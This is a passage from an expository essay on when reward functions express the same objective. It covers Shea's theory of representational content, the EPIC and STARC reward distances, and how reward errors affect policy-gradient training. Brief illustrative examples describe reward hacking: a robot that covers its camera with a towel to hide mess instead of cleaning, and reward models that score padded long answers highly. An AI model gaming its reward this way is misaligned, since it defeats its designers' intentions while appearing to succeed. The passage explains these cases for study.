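| Comparisons of clips without mistakes | Not always | Not always |
| Choices between gambles over complete runs | Yes | Yes |

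All of these answers assume that the robot will work in the environment the data came from.

### Moving to another environment

The two rewards for carrying a vase agreed only because the floor was wet. Suppose leaving the vase where it is earns 5 under both. On the wet floor, carrying it earns 8 under both, so the robot should carry it.

| Chance of dropping the vase | Carrying, if a delivery earns 10 and a drop −10 | Carrying, if a delivery earns 0 and a drop 80 |
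|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 8 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 |

Under the reward function that rewards drops, the robot should leave the vase alone on a dry floor, where it drops the vase 1% of the time, and carry it on a very slippery floor. Under the sensible reward function, it should not carry the vase on the slippery floor. Demonstrations on the original floor can't distinguish the two functions, because an agent chooses between actions by their average reward.

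Skalse and Abate prove that whenever a new environment responds even slightly differently to the agent's actions, some rewards that fit the old data equally well will have different optimal policies in it. In one of their examples, a grid is slippery during the demonstrations and dry afterwards. Two rewards that both favour moving right on the slippery grid become exact opposites on the dry one.

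Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble, because shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was designed for. Suppose a robot can go to the kitchen directly or through the hall. Adding 90 for entering the hall and subtracting 100 for leaving it one step later makes no difference when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.8, the route through the hall gains 10, and when γ is 0.95, it loses 5. Larger shaping rewards can make the distortion arbitrarily large.

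These results concern the worst case, and designers can avoid some of them by restricting the rewards they consider. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, not on the next state, redistribution is impossible. But this restriction helps only if the intended reward has that form, and shaping can still remain. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a very general class of environments, demonstrations in one environment cannot rule out shaping or any change to rewards for steps the demonstrator never takes. In this setting, the shaping terms depend on the average potential of the next state, so they may no longer cancel when the environment changes.

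Another solution is to collect data in several environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn a transferable reward. They assume rewards that depend only on the state and the action, so redistribution doesn't arise. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

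Some environments reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, another 2026 paper, gives an example of two environments where a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second may not. Full identification isn't always necessary for transfer. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 result guarantees transfer without it if the environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways.

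### Sameness depends on the use

Whether two reward functions express the same objective therefore depends on what someone will do with them. If the robot can always achieve A, (10, 2, 5) is as good as the intended reward. If the designers care about imperfect policies or gambles, they need the whole ordering, and only (5, 3, 0) is adequate. If the robot may move to another house, matching the ordering in the first house isn't enough.

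Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can rank the results of an action differently even when they order policies the same way in every environment. In their example, only one action in one state earns anything. Under one reward, it earns 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.5 if it moves to another state. Under the other, these numbers are swapped. The action always earns something positive, so under both rewards, the better policy in any environment is the one that takes it more, with earlier times counting for more.

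A stricter standard requires agreement about every gamble over complete runs, including gambles that no policy could produce. Only shaping and positive scaling meet this standard. But in some uses even scaling changes the result, such as when training a language model with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Suppose the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often and the penalty has a weight of 2. Training on (10, 6, 0) should produce a policy that chooses A 88% of the time, whereas (5, 3, 0) gives 69%. Designers can correct for this by halving the penalty weight when they use (5, 3, 0).

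Shaping can also matter in practice, since a robot may learn a task from a shaped reward but never learn it from the original. The two rewards still rank policies the same way, so by that standard they have the same content.

Identity is the only standard that suits every use, but it is too strict for a theory of content because it implies that designers who switch from dollars to cents have changed their objective. It seems better to choose a standard that fits the intention. A family that wants its vases intact presumably wants this on dry floors as well as wet ones, so a function that rewards broken vases doesn't express what they want, even if it produces perfect behaviour in their current house.

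Once someone has chosen a use, two reward functions are either equivalent for that use or not. Similarly, a thermostat dial marked in Celsius and one marked in Fahrenheit can have exactly the same setting, even though their numbers differ. For rewards that are not equivalent, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to measure how far apart they are.

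## Content fixed by approximate success at a task

The internal states that guide an animal or a robot often work well, even though they rarely match the world exactly. Success semantics defines content by the conditions that guarantee success, but unforeseen obstacles can cause failure even when the proposed conditions hold. Shea instead asks which relation between a system's states and the world explains the success the system has actually had.

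### Task functions and exploitable relations

Shea's explanation starts from a system's task functions, the robust outcomes that selection, training or design has favoured. An outcome is robust if the system produces it across a range of inputs and external conditions. A robust outcome can also be a task function because it has helped an organism survive.

Shea's simplest example is a device that moves along a line until it reaches a charger, as a cleaning robot might find its dock in a corridor. One register, r, holds a number that changes with the robot's position, and another, t, holds the position of the dock. The robot subtracts r from t and drives at a speed proportional to the difference. If it is at 3 metres and the dock is at 10, the difference is 7, so it sets off quickly, slows as it gets closer and stops when the difference is 0. If someone pushes it back, it drives forward again.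 If t changed at random after each outing until the robot happened to recharge, and recharging then fixed the value of t, reaching the dock would be a task function that the robot had acquired by learning.

The robot succeeds because its registers have what Shea calls exploitable relations to the corridor. One of these is correlation. When r is 3, the robot is more likely to be at 3 metres, and for the same reason wherever it works. Another is structural correspondence, like that between a map and a city.

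But a register correlates with many things. If there is a lamp at one end of the corridor, r correlates with brightness as well as position. Shea chooses between them by looking at how each would explain the robot's success. The correlation with position explains directly why subtracting r from t gets the robot to its dock. The correlation with brightness explains this only if we add that brightness depends on position. Shea calls the direct explanation "unmediated", and holds that a state represents whatever condition appears in an unmediated explanation of how the system performs its task functions, so r represents position.

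The states can have different contents because the explanation has to cover all of them together. If r and t both represented the distance to the dock, subtracting one from the other would be pointless.

### The rat's map

Rats have neurons called place cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, though the cells aren't arranged in the brain like places on a map. When a rat rests, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken, and before it sets off, they fire in sequences that match routes to food.

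Shea supposes that the rat goes through several of these sequences and follows the shortest. The neuroscientist John Krakauer doubts that the sequences cause the rat's choice, and Shea agrees that the evidence isn't conclusive. But if they do cause it, the rat uses activation between cells as a substitute for nearness between places, and Shea concludes that the activation represents the nearness.

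Millikan objected to Cummins that shared structure is too easy to find. Shea agrees and adds three requirements. The rat's brain must respond to the relation between the cells, the matching relation between places must matter to the rat's task, and the correspondence must directly explain how the rat performs that task. A correspondence between places and the colours of the cells would not count, because nothing in the rat's brain responds to those colours.

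Shea first defines structural correspondence as exact, then calls this an idealisation. Suppose one cell in a rat's brain activates another after 10 milliseconds, and this delay corresponds to a distance of 10 centimetres. The two places the cells represent might actually be 10.4 centimetres apart. Shea says the correspondence is then "approximately instantiated" and can still explain what the rat does.

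Suppose a rat can take two routes to some food, one of 100 centimetres and one of 140. The rat's cells overestimate the first by 5% and underestimate the second by 5%, so they represent the routes as 105 and 133 centimetres. The rat still takes the shorter one. If the second route were only 104 centimetres, the same errors would give 105 and 99. The rat would take the longer route, but it would walk only 4 centimetres further than necessary. An approximate correspondence therefore explains why the rat nearly always takes a short route, but not always the shortest.

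Allowing approximate correspondences adds many more candidates for the content. Each millisecond might correspond to 1 centimetre or to 1.02 centimetres, and both would roughly fit. Shea compares candidates by how closely each correspondence held on the occasions that explain the rat's success. A closer fit usually counts in a candidate's favour.

But the content need not be whatever the delays match most accurately. Suppose the delays happened to match differences in brightness between places even better than they matched distances. Distance would still be the content, because brightness could help explain the rat's short routes only through its relation to distance. How closely the delays match distances should also agree with how often the rat succeeds. If the rat takes a needlessly long route on one trip in five, a correspondence that held on every trip would not explain those failures.

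### The evidential test

Shea's evidential test is a practical way to look for content. One compares how making each candidate relation more or less accurate would change the system's chance of performing its task. The relation whose improvement would most raise that chance, and whose deterioration would most lower it, is a good candidate.

Suppose the docking robot's register is right about the robot's position on 95% of trips, and the robot reaches its dock only on those trips. Suppose also that brightness is a reliable guide to position on 97% of trips. The robot would always reach its dock if the register tracked position perfectly, but only on 97% of trips if it tracked brightness perfectly. Position therefore does better on the test, and would do so even if the register currently tracked brightness more closely than position.

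Shea also applies the test to an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues (2016), in which people learned about cartoon birds with different leg and neck lengths. Distances between patterns of brain activity corresponded to how similar two birds were in both lengths, which helps to explain how people could turn one bird into another with little unnecessary adjustment. A closer match to leg length alone would improve their performance less, and a closer match to the overall size of the picture would hardly improve it at all. The test therefore favours similarity in both lengths as the content.

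The test can miss a register's content if the robot has a backup system, because making the register less accurate may then do no harm. The test also has to exclude artificial conditions, such as "at 3 metres, and nothing anywhere is malfunctioning". The robot would do better still if r tracked this condition, but it is a poor candidate for a cause of the robot's past success.

### What the argument for approximation establishes

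The reasoning behind Shea's tolerance of inexact relations has five steps:

1. We attribute content to a system's states in order to explain its successes by correct representation and its failures by misrepresentation.
2. A relation can explain past successes only if it held, at least roughly, when they occurred.
3. In real animals and machines, the relevant relations are almost never exact.
4. If only an exact relation could give a state content, almost no state would have any, and the explanations in step 1 would have nothing to refer to.
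5. So a relation that holds only approximately can give a state its content.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, since neurons are noisy and wheels slip. But it is easy to draw too strong a conclusion from the argument. That a relation held approximately doesn't mean that the content itself is approximate. If the two places are 10.4 centimetres apart, the 10-millisecond delay could have any of these contents:

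| What the delay represents | Is it correct? |
|---|---|
| The places are exactly 10 cm apart | No, but it is close enough to be useful |
| The places are between 9 and 11 cm apart | Yes |
| They are exactly 10 cm or exactly 10.4 cm apart, with no fact about which of these it represents | There is no definite answer |

The argument supports the claim that a state can get an exact content from a relation that held only roughly. Papineau, or anyone else who thinks contents are exact, could accept all five steps. Shea also allows for less precise contents, such as "quite close", and for cases in which several contents explain the system's success equally well, but these further claims need evidence about the particular system.

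The evidential test can supply some of this evidence. If a rat would take better routes by representing distances to the nearest centimetre than by representing them only as near or far, the test favours the finer content, as Shea thinks it does for place cells. If differences of less than a centimetre never affected which route was best, nothing in the rat's past would favour an exact distance rather than a small range of distances.

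The same choice arises for goals. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room within half a degree of that. It may have an exact goal that it nearly achieves, or a rough goal that it fully achieves. It does its job equally well either way, so we can't tell from its usefulness which goal it has.

### How error survives

On Shea's theory, a state can be wrong even though its content depends on what works. The content comes from a pattern over many past occasions, and the state can depart from that pattern on the present one. If r reads 1 metre too high, for example, the robot will stop 1 metre short of its dock.

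A system can also succeed at its task despite an inaccurate representation, or fail despite an accurate one. The robot with the faulty register will reach its dock if someone has moved the dock 1 metre closer, and a robot with perfect registers will fail if someone has shut a door in front of it.

A system's history also matters when the system changes. Shea imagines a machine that robustly catches objects and another that robustly misses them. Suppose a fault turns the first into a copy of the second. On Shea's theory, the faulty machine's misses are failures, because feedback had reinforced catching. If content depended only on what a system is disposed to do now, the machine would have acquired a new function, and each miss would be a success.

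So a machine assembled by chance has no content at first. The earlier difficulty about an engineer who randomly alters a network's parameters therefore remains, but it is milder than it was for Papineau. If the altered network goes on learning, it can soon acquire task functions, and contents along with them. It can't do so if the engineer freezes it immediately, because nothing will have reinforced the new behaviour.

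Fixing content by success at a task does rule out errors that improve the only behavior a state controls. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes an animal that represents a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and so runs faster, which helps it survive. Shea replies that if the state only controls how fast the animal runs, and this speed is best for a predator at 30 feet, then the state represents 30 feet and there is no mistake. The state could represent 20 feet if the animal also used it for something else, such as aiming a stone.

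### A separate standard of accuracy

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks no theory of this sort can explain representation. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that there is "a root mismatch between representational error and error of biological function". Evolution favours survival and reproduction, and inaccuracy sometimes helps with both. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge holds that representations by nature have conditions for being correct, so they can't be reduced to states that merely correlate with something useful.

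Burge finds a standard of accuracy in perception that is separate from usefulness. People can see that a plate is round from many angles, even though the shape it projects onto the eye changes. Burge takes this ability, called perceptual constancy, as evidence that the visual system's job is to represent the objective world accurately. If a system only responds usefully to a stimulus, we can explain what it does by its correlations and its biological function, and calling its states accurate adds nothing to the explanation.

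Shea agrees that accuracy and usefulness are different, but denies that this refutes the theory, because the theory allows a system to misrepresent and still succeed, or to represent correctly and still fail. He allows that conscious perception may need a different account. For simpler states, he thinks we can say more than Burge does, who explains representation and correctness in terms of each other. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, also finds Burge's arguments against reducing representation to biological function unconvincing.

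Shea's argument is stronger for artificial systems. It is hard to see what could set a standard of accuracy for the docking robot's register other than the job the register does. Peacocke's animal is a harder case, because many people will feel that it has the distance wrong however well it runs.

### Appropriateness instead of accuracy

Another response gives up accuracy as the basic standard. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, doubts that perceptual constancy shows what Burge thinks it does. People tend to give too small a size when experimenters ask them how big a distant object looks. They do better when asked for its real size, but young children who can't yet reason about the effects of distance give the same answer to both questions. This suggests that the correction comes from judgement rather than perception. Springle also points to computer vision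 systems that keep a camera trained on a moving suspect without identifying what they are following.

Springle proposes that perceptual states are instructions for action. An instruction is appropriate if carrying it out in the present situation would meet the need that the action serves. An animal's perceptual state would be in error if, for example, it were an instruction to eat something that won't nourish the animal. On this view, the error isn't a false description, because the perceptual state doesn't describe the thing.

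This seems a natural way to think about a robot whose network turns camera images directly into movements, but it has two drawbacks as a general account of objectives. Springle ties appropriateness to the perceiver's needs, and a cleaning robot needs little apart from electricity, so the standard of appropriateness would have to come from its task or its owners. The proposal also makes representing correctly nearly the same as succeeding at the task. Papineau's thirsty monkey set off for a dried-up stream and found a pool on the way. An instruction to go in that direction would have been appropriate, because following it met the monkey's need for water. To say what the monkey got wrong, we would need to exclude accidental success or bring back a belief about the stream.

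### Content without success, and content as a gloss

Other critics question Shea's emphasis on explaining success. Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, argues that cognitive science explains why behaviour differs from what chance would predict, whether or not the behaviour succeeds at anything. For example, people who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to say "lamp" when asked to name some furniture, and someone may throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration. Scientists may explain both behaviours in terms of representations, but it makes little sense to call either one a success or a failure.

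Rupert also doubts that brains compute precise functions, since much of what they do is noisy and improvised. Rupert suggests measuring statistically how much various relations between a brain state and the world contribute to behaviour. For example, researchers could ask how well the past correlation between a brain state and Pat's presence predicts whether someone greets Pat.

Shea replies that calling something a success in the relevant sense doesn't praise it, since correct representation can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person. Representation is distinctive because misrepresentation can explain why something went wrong. Correlations and their effects occur throughout the sciences, so a theory that includes only these doesn't explain what is special about representation.

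Rupert's objection is weaker for trained AI systems than for people, because engineers usually know what their training rewarded. But an AI system can do things that its training never rewarded or punished, and those may lack the success that Shea's theory requires.

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts most of Shea's account of how systems work but denies that these workings determine content. Egan's example is the frog that snaps at flies, but the point also applies to the docking robot. The robot's register r correlates with brightness as objectively as with position. The explanation that mentions position is simpler, but Egan argues that preferring simple explanations is a fact about theorists, not about the system. On Egan's view, "r represents position" is a convenient gloss on a set of correlations, and the scientific explanation would lose nothing without it.

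Shea answers that causal explanations describe objective dependence in the world, and that every science relies on them. This seems right about brightness. If someone moved the lamp, the robot would reach its dock if its register still tracked position, but not if it still tracked brightness. Shea has no such answer where the candidates always coincided. The register t could represent the location of the dock or of a place worth reaching, and Shea accepts that its content is indeterminate between them. If an engineer then chooses one description for convenience, Egan is right about that choice.

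### Scores that track helpfulness and length

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that chatbot reward models meant to score helpfulness often give high scores to long answers, whether or not the answers are helpful. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the correlation between score and length on one benchmark as 0.27 for one reward model and 0.37 for another. A correlation of 1 would mean that a longer answer always scored higher.

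These figures don't show that the scores represent length. Longer answers may often be more helpful, and people may prefer them even when they aren't more helpful. Under Shea's theory, we find out what the scores represent by asking what task they perform.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs, the longer answer is more helpful and people choose it. In the other 20, the shorter answer is more helpful, but people choose it only 10 times. The evidential test then asks how a reward model would do if its scores tracked just one thing perfectly:

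| What the scores track | Pairs where it favours the more helpful answer | Pairs where it favours the answer people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 100 | 90 |
| Length | 80 | 90 |
| People's choices | 90 | 100 |

Under this test, the model's scores represent helpfulness if its task is to pick helpful answers, and people's choices if its task is to predict those choices. In neither case would the scores represent length, even if they currently tracked length most closely, because length helps with both tasks only by correlating with helpfulness and with what people choose.

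Under this theory, a model therefore makes an error when it gives a high score to a padded, unhelpful answer that people would reject. If the scores instead represented whatever they correlated with best, and that was length, the high score would be correct.

A component inside the model could still represent length, just as the robot's two registers represent different things. Removing such a component isn't always an improvement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Bu and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the connection between length and reward. Length evidently gave the reward models some useful information, because both methods made them worse at predicting people's preferences overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

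### When training and design disagree

The table has two columns because a task function can come from either training or design. The designers wanted a model that picks helpful answers, but training reinforced predicting people's choices. In 10 of the 100 pairs, people chose the longer, less helpful answer. Scoring that answer higher is correct by the standard of training but wrong by the standard of design.

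Shea accepts that different sources of function can conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, and so acquire a task function that does nothing for its survival. A person could use a glow-worm's glow to switch on the heating when it gets dark, though evolution selected the glow for something else. Shea says that in such cases a system may have several conflicting task functions, and representational explanations work less well than when all the sources agree.

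So we can't use the theory to decide which of the two contents a reward model's scores have. An engineer who says the model "misjudges helpfulness" and another who says it "correctly predicts a bad choice" can both be right. They need to say which function they mean, because the remedies differ. If the model predicts people's choices badly, more comparisons of the same kind may help. If it accurately predicts bad choices, the designers need better judges or a different question.

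A designer's intention also isn't enough to create a task function, because the system must produce the intended outcome robustly. Suppose a robot trained on the camera reward has only ever learned to drop a towel over its camera. Its designers meant it to clean the house, but it has never done so, so cleaning the house is not one of its task functions. Its training instead reinforced keeping mess out of view. So on Shea's theory, design contributes nothing to the content of the robot's states when the robot completely fails to do what its designers intended.

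That is less of a problem if the designers' intention supplies the target of a learned objective and not its content, because the designers can still say that the robot has the wrong goal. If design also determined the content, some mismatches would be harder to describe. For example, if a robot usually cleaned the house but did so by clearing everything off the floor, its design could give its goal the intended content even though its training had reinforced something else.

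*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the two main stages of training give a language model different tasks. Learning to predict text reinforces probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Reinforcement learning from human feedback selects answers partly for what they mean, so the model can acquire the task of answering correctly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise says that human feedback may give models functions that concern the world and not just text, and cites Shea's view that learning can be enough to give a system's internal states content.

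Suppose a model has read a popular myth far more often than the truth. An internal state that favours the myth is correct as a prediction of text, but it is an error if the model's task is now to answer truthfully. Whether that is its task depends on the people who rated its answers. If they believed the myth too, training on their ratings reinforced it.

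## How close is close enough: distance, regret and useful errors

Designers rarely get a reward function exactly equivalent to the one they intended, so they need to know how much a given difference matters. A common measure is regret, the value they lose under the intended reward function by optimising a different one.

The same error in a reward function can do no harm in one situation and a lot in another. In the cleaning example, the family values a clean house (A), a clean ground floor (B) and a dirty house (C) at 10, 6 and 0. A robot that values them at 10, 2 and 5 still chooses A when it can. If someone locks the door to the stairs, the robot can't reach A and chooses C over B, so the family gets 0 instead of 6.

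In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use a similar example to criticise the usual check on a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. In a house with no locked doors, the reward (10, 2, 5) would pass this check. A good reward can also fail the check if the training algorithm optimises the reward poorly. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions without training a policy.

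### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two reward functions by the straight-line distance between them, with their values as coordinates, is the obvious method but can be very misleading. Multiplying the family's values by 10 gives 100, 60 and 0, which are about 105 away from the originals but lead to exactly the same choices. Dividing the original values by 1,000 gives 0.01, 0.006 and 0. Negating these smaller numbers reverses every preference but moves them by only about 0.02. Skalse and colleagues point out that the same is true of any reward function that isn't constant.

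A useful distance should be zero whenever two reward functions are equivalent, even if their numbers differ. A distance that can be zero between two different functions is called a pseudometric, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that researchers use pseudometrics to compare rewards for this reason.

Gleave and colleagues call their pseudometric Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first step removes potential shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for taking a random action in state s and ending up in a random state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The standardised reward is

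C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Suppose a house has only a dock and a hall, and the robot's whole reward is the shaping from the earlier example, with γ at 0.9. The robot gets 9 for driving into the hall, −10 for leaving it, −1 for staying in it and 0 for staying in the dock. So m is 4.5 for the dock and −5.5 for the hall, and M is −0.5. The standardised reward for driving into the hall is 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45, which is 0. The other three standardised rewards are also 0, because this reward doesn't favour any policy over another.

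The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over some range of steps, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

A single choice between outcomes involves no shaping, so we can calculate the correlation directly from the values of A, B and C:

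| Learned values | Straight-line distance from (10, 6, 0) | Correlation distance | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0 | 5.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 9, 0 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 30% |
| 10, 2, 5 | 6.4 | 0.49 | 75% |
| −10, −6, 0 | 23.3 | 1 | 100% |

The last column shows the most the family could lose, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst policies, when the robot switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned values. With (10, 9, 0), the worst switch is from a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C to always reaching B, which lowers the family's average from 9 to 6. With (10, 2, 5), it is from reaching A 37.5% of the time and B otherwise to always leaving the house dirty, which lowers the average from 7.5 to 0. The correlation distance puts the four sets of values in the right order, but the straight-line distance puts (5, 3, 0) further away than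 (10, 9, 0).

### What EPIC can and cannot guarantee

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one produced policies that scored about −5.5, while two at distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to scores of −27 and −31. The two closer rewards also did far better than the others after the researchers moved the wall.

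The result depends on which steps the comparison covers. Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except that it gives a larger reward near a false goal on the far side of the wall. Over an expert policy's steps, Mirage was less than 0.001 from the true reward, because an expert never goes near the false goal. Over a mixture of expert and random steps, the distance was 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.

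EPIC also comes with a theoretical guarantee. If D is the distance between the true reward R and a learned one, then a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K is larger when the comparison gives less coverage to the steps that the two optimal policies take. This limit can be very loose. With 10 states and 4 actions, a comparison that gives all 400 possible steps equal weight could have a K as high as 400. If γ is 0.9 and every reward is between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 20, but even at a distance of 0.01, the formula allows a regret of up to 640. The limit is informative only at distances below about 0.0003.

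Skalse and colleagues have two further objections. First, the limit scales with the size of the rewards, not with how much a policy can gain or lose. Suppose the true reward includes 1,000 for jumping from the kitchen to the attic in one step, which no policy can do. This raises ‖R‖, and with it the regret the formula allows, but the family's loss is just as serious as before. Second, a large EPIC distance doesn't always mean anything is wrong, because some rewards that rank policies identically in every environment are still a positive distance apart.

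*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a more practical problem. To standardise a learned reward, EPIC has to evaluate it on steps unlike any it was trained on, such as the jump to the attic. The reward may be inaccurate on those steps, and any errors affect the distance.

### STARC

STARC, whose name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to avoid these problems. Calculating one takes three steps:

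1. **Standardise.** Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s with the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), minus V(s). This shows how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy from the start.
2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its overall size, so that only the proportions matter.
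3. **Measure.** Calculate the distance between the two normalised rewards.

The first step removes redistribution over next states as well as shaping. For example, the two rewards for carrying a vase across a wet floor differ under EPIC, but their STARC distance is zero on the wet floor and more than zero on a dry one.

Skalse and Abate use a version that halves the final distance, so it runs from 0 to 1. For a single choice, the same calculation gives the correlation distances in the table above. They had previously classified rewards only as equivalent or not, so they couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

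STARC distances limit regret from both sides. Suppose the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another. Moving to the higher-ranked policy may lose some true value, which we can express as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that there are positive constants U and L such that, at a distance of d:

- No such move loses more than U × d.
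- Some such move loses at least L × d.

In the table, the greatest loss is always between one and two times the distance. If U is 2, designers who can accept a loss of 5% need a reward within 0.025 of the true one. The upper limit applies to half-trained policies as well as optimal ones. The lower limit means that whenever the distance is large, a large loss is possible. Any other distance with both limits can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

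Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because if the robot's actions have no effect on its reward, even the wrong reward does no harm. STARC avoids this problem by taking the environment into account, so the distance is zero in a house where nothing the robot does affects its reward. But designers have to recalculate the distance for each new house.

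Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments. Distance correlated with regret at 0.78 for EPIC, 0.86 for the STARC distance most like it, and 0.87 for another version of STARC. The environments had only 32 states, and the regret concerned only optimal policies.

Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others, using an unhalved version of STARC, which runs from 0 to 2. They estimated distances of 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order is right, but the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward, so its distance should have been 0, and an engineer who saw only the 0.90 might have rejected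 a good reward.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

A small STARC distance limits how much harm a reward can do, but it doesn't show how well the reward will work in training. Training starts from a particular policy and improves it gradually, and a reward with errors can sometimes lead to a good policy faster than the true reward would.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this for policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE and most of those used to train language models. In their model, the policy gives each possible output a number called a logit, and an output's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. In the simplest case, where raising one output's logit has no direct effect on the others, each logit grows at the rate

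p × (r − average reward)

where p is the output's current probability and r is its reward. An output with a high reward therefore gains very slowly if the policy hardly ever produces it.

Suppose a chatbot can give an excellent, a passable or a useless answer:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Logit growth under the true reward | Logit growth if the passable answer earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
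| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0074 | 0.0099 |
| Passable | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.005 |
| Useless | 0.49 | 0 | −0.127 | −0.0049 |

The average true reward is 0.26. At first, the passable answer's logit grows about 16 times as fast as the excellent answer's, because the chatbot gives the passable answer 50 times as often. If the designers wrongly give the passable answer a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer's logit grows.

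Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output is unlikely enough at the start, this kind of error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount. Under the true reward, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the middling output and then hardly changes. They saw the same thing in simulations where the best output had a reward of 1, the middling one 0.8 and the rest −1. When they lowered the middling output's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best output.

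The error also slows early progress. Under the true reward, the chatbot quickly replaces useless answers with passable ones, so its average true reward at first rises about 300 times as fast as with the error. Designers who can train only briefly should therefore keep the reward of 0.5.

Other errors make little difference. If the useless answer earned 0.1 instead of 0, its reward would still be below average, and training would still make it less likely. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign. Errors in the rewards of very unlikely outputs are also benign, but only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues prove this only for outputs whose starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

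The most familiar harmful error is giving a bad output a higher reward than the best one, so that training eventually favours the bad output. Shang and colleagues identify a less obvious error, giving a bad output a middling reward. The policy may then get stuck on that output, even if the best one earns more.

These proofs concern a simplified policy with a single prompt. The results also depend on how similar the outputs are. If learning to give passable answers also makes excellent ones more likely, rewarding passable answers may do no harm.

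Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. This can happen if the model almost never satisfies both at first, because it then earns the reward too rarely to learn from it.

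### Does ranking accuracy predict good training?

Researchers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the model scores a better answer above a worse one. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose the family values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, but a reward gives them 10, 0.01 and 0. The robot currently reaches B half the time, C half the time and A never. The reward ranks all three correctly, but B's logit grows 600 times more slowly than it would under the family's values.

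Razin, Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). The less a reward varies across the outputs a policy is likely to produce, the longer training must take, however accurate the reward is. The best reward therefore depends on the policy, since the same reward may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical outputs and nearly equal scores to another's.

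They tested this by training a language model with several reward models. To make the experiment affordable, they used another reward model's scores as the true reward. They also built a version of the true reward that ranked every answer correctly but gave likely answers similar scores. All the rewards were on the same scale.

The perfectly accurate reward whose scores were close together improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Some inaccurate reward models worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

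Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with the variation in scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variation and accuracy, with accuracy measured on other models' answers too, had the highest correlation, 0.94. One of the six was the perfectly accurate reward with similar scores, which the researchers had designed to make training slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

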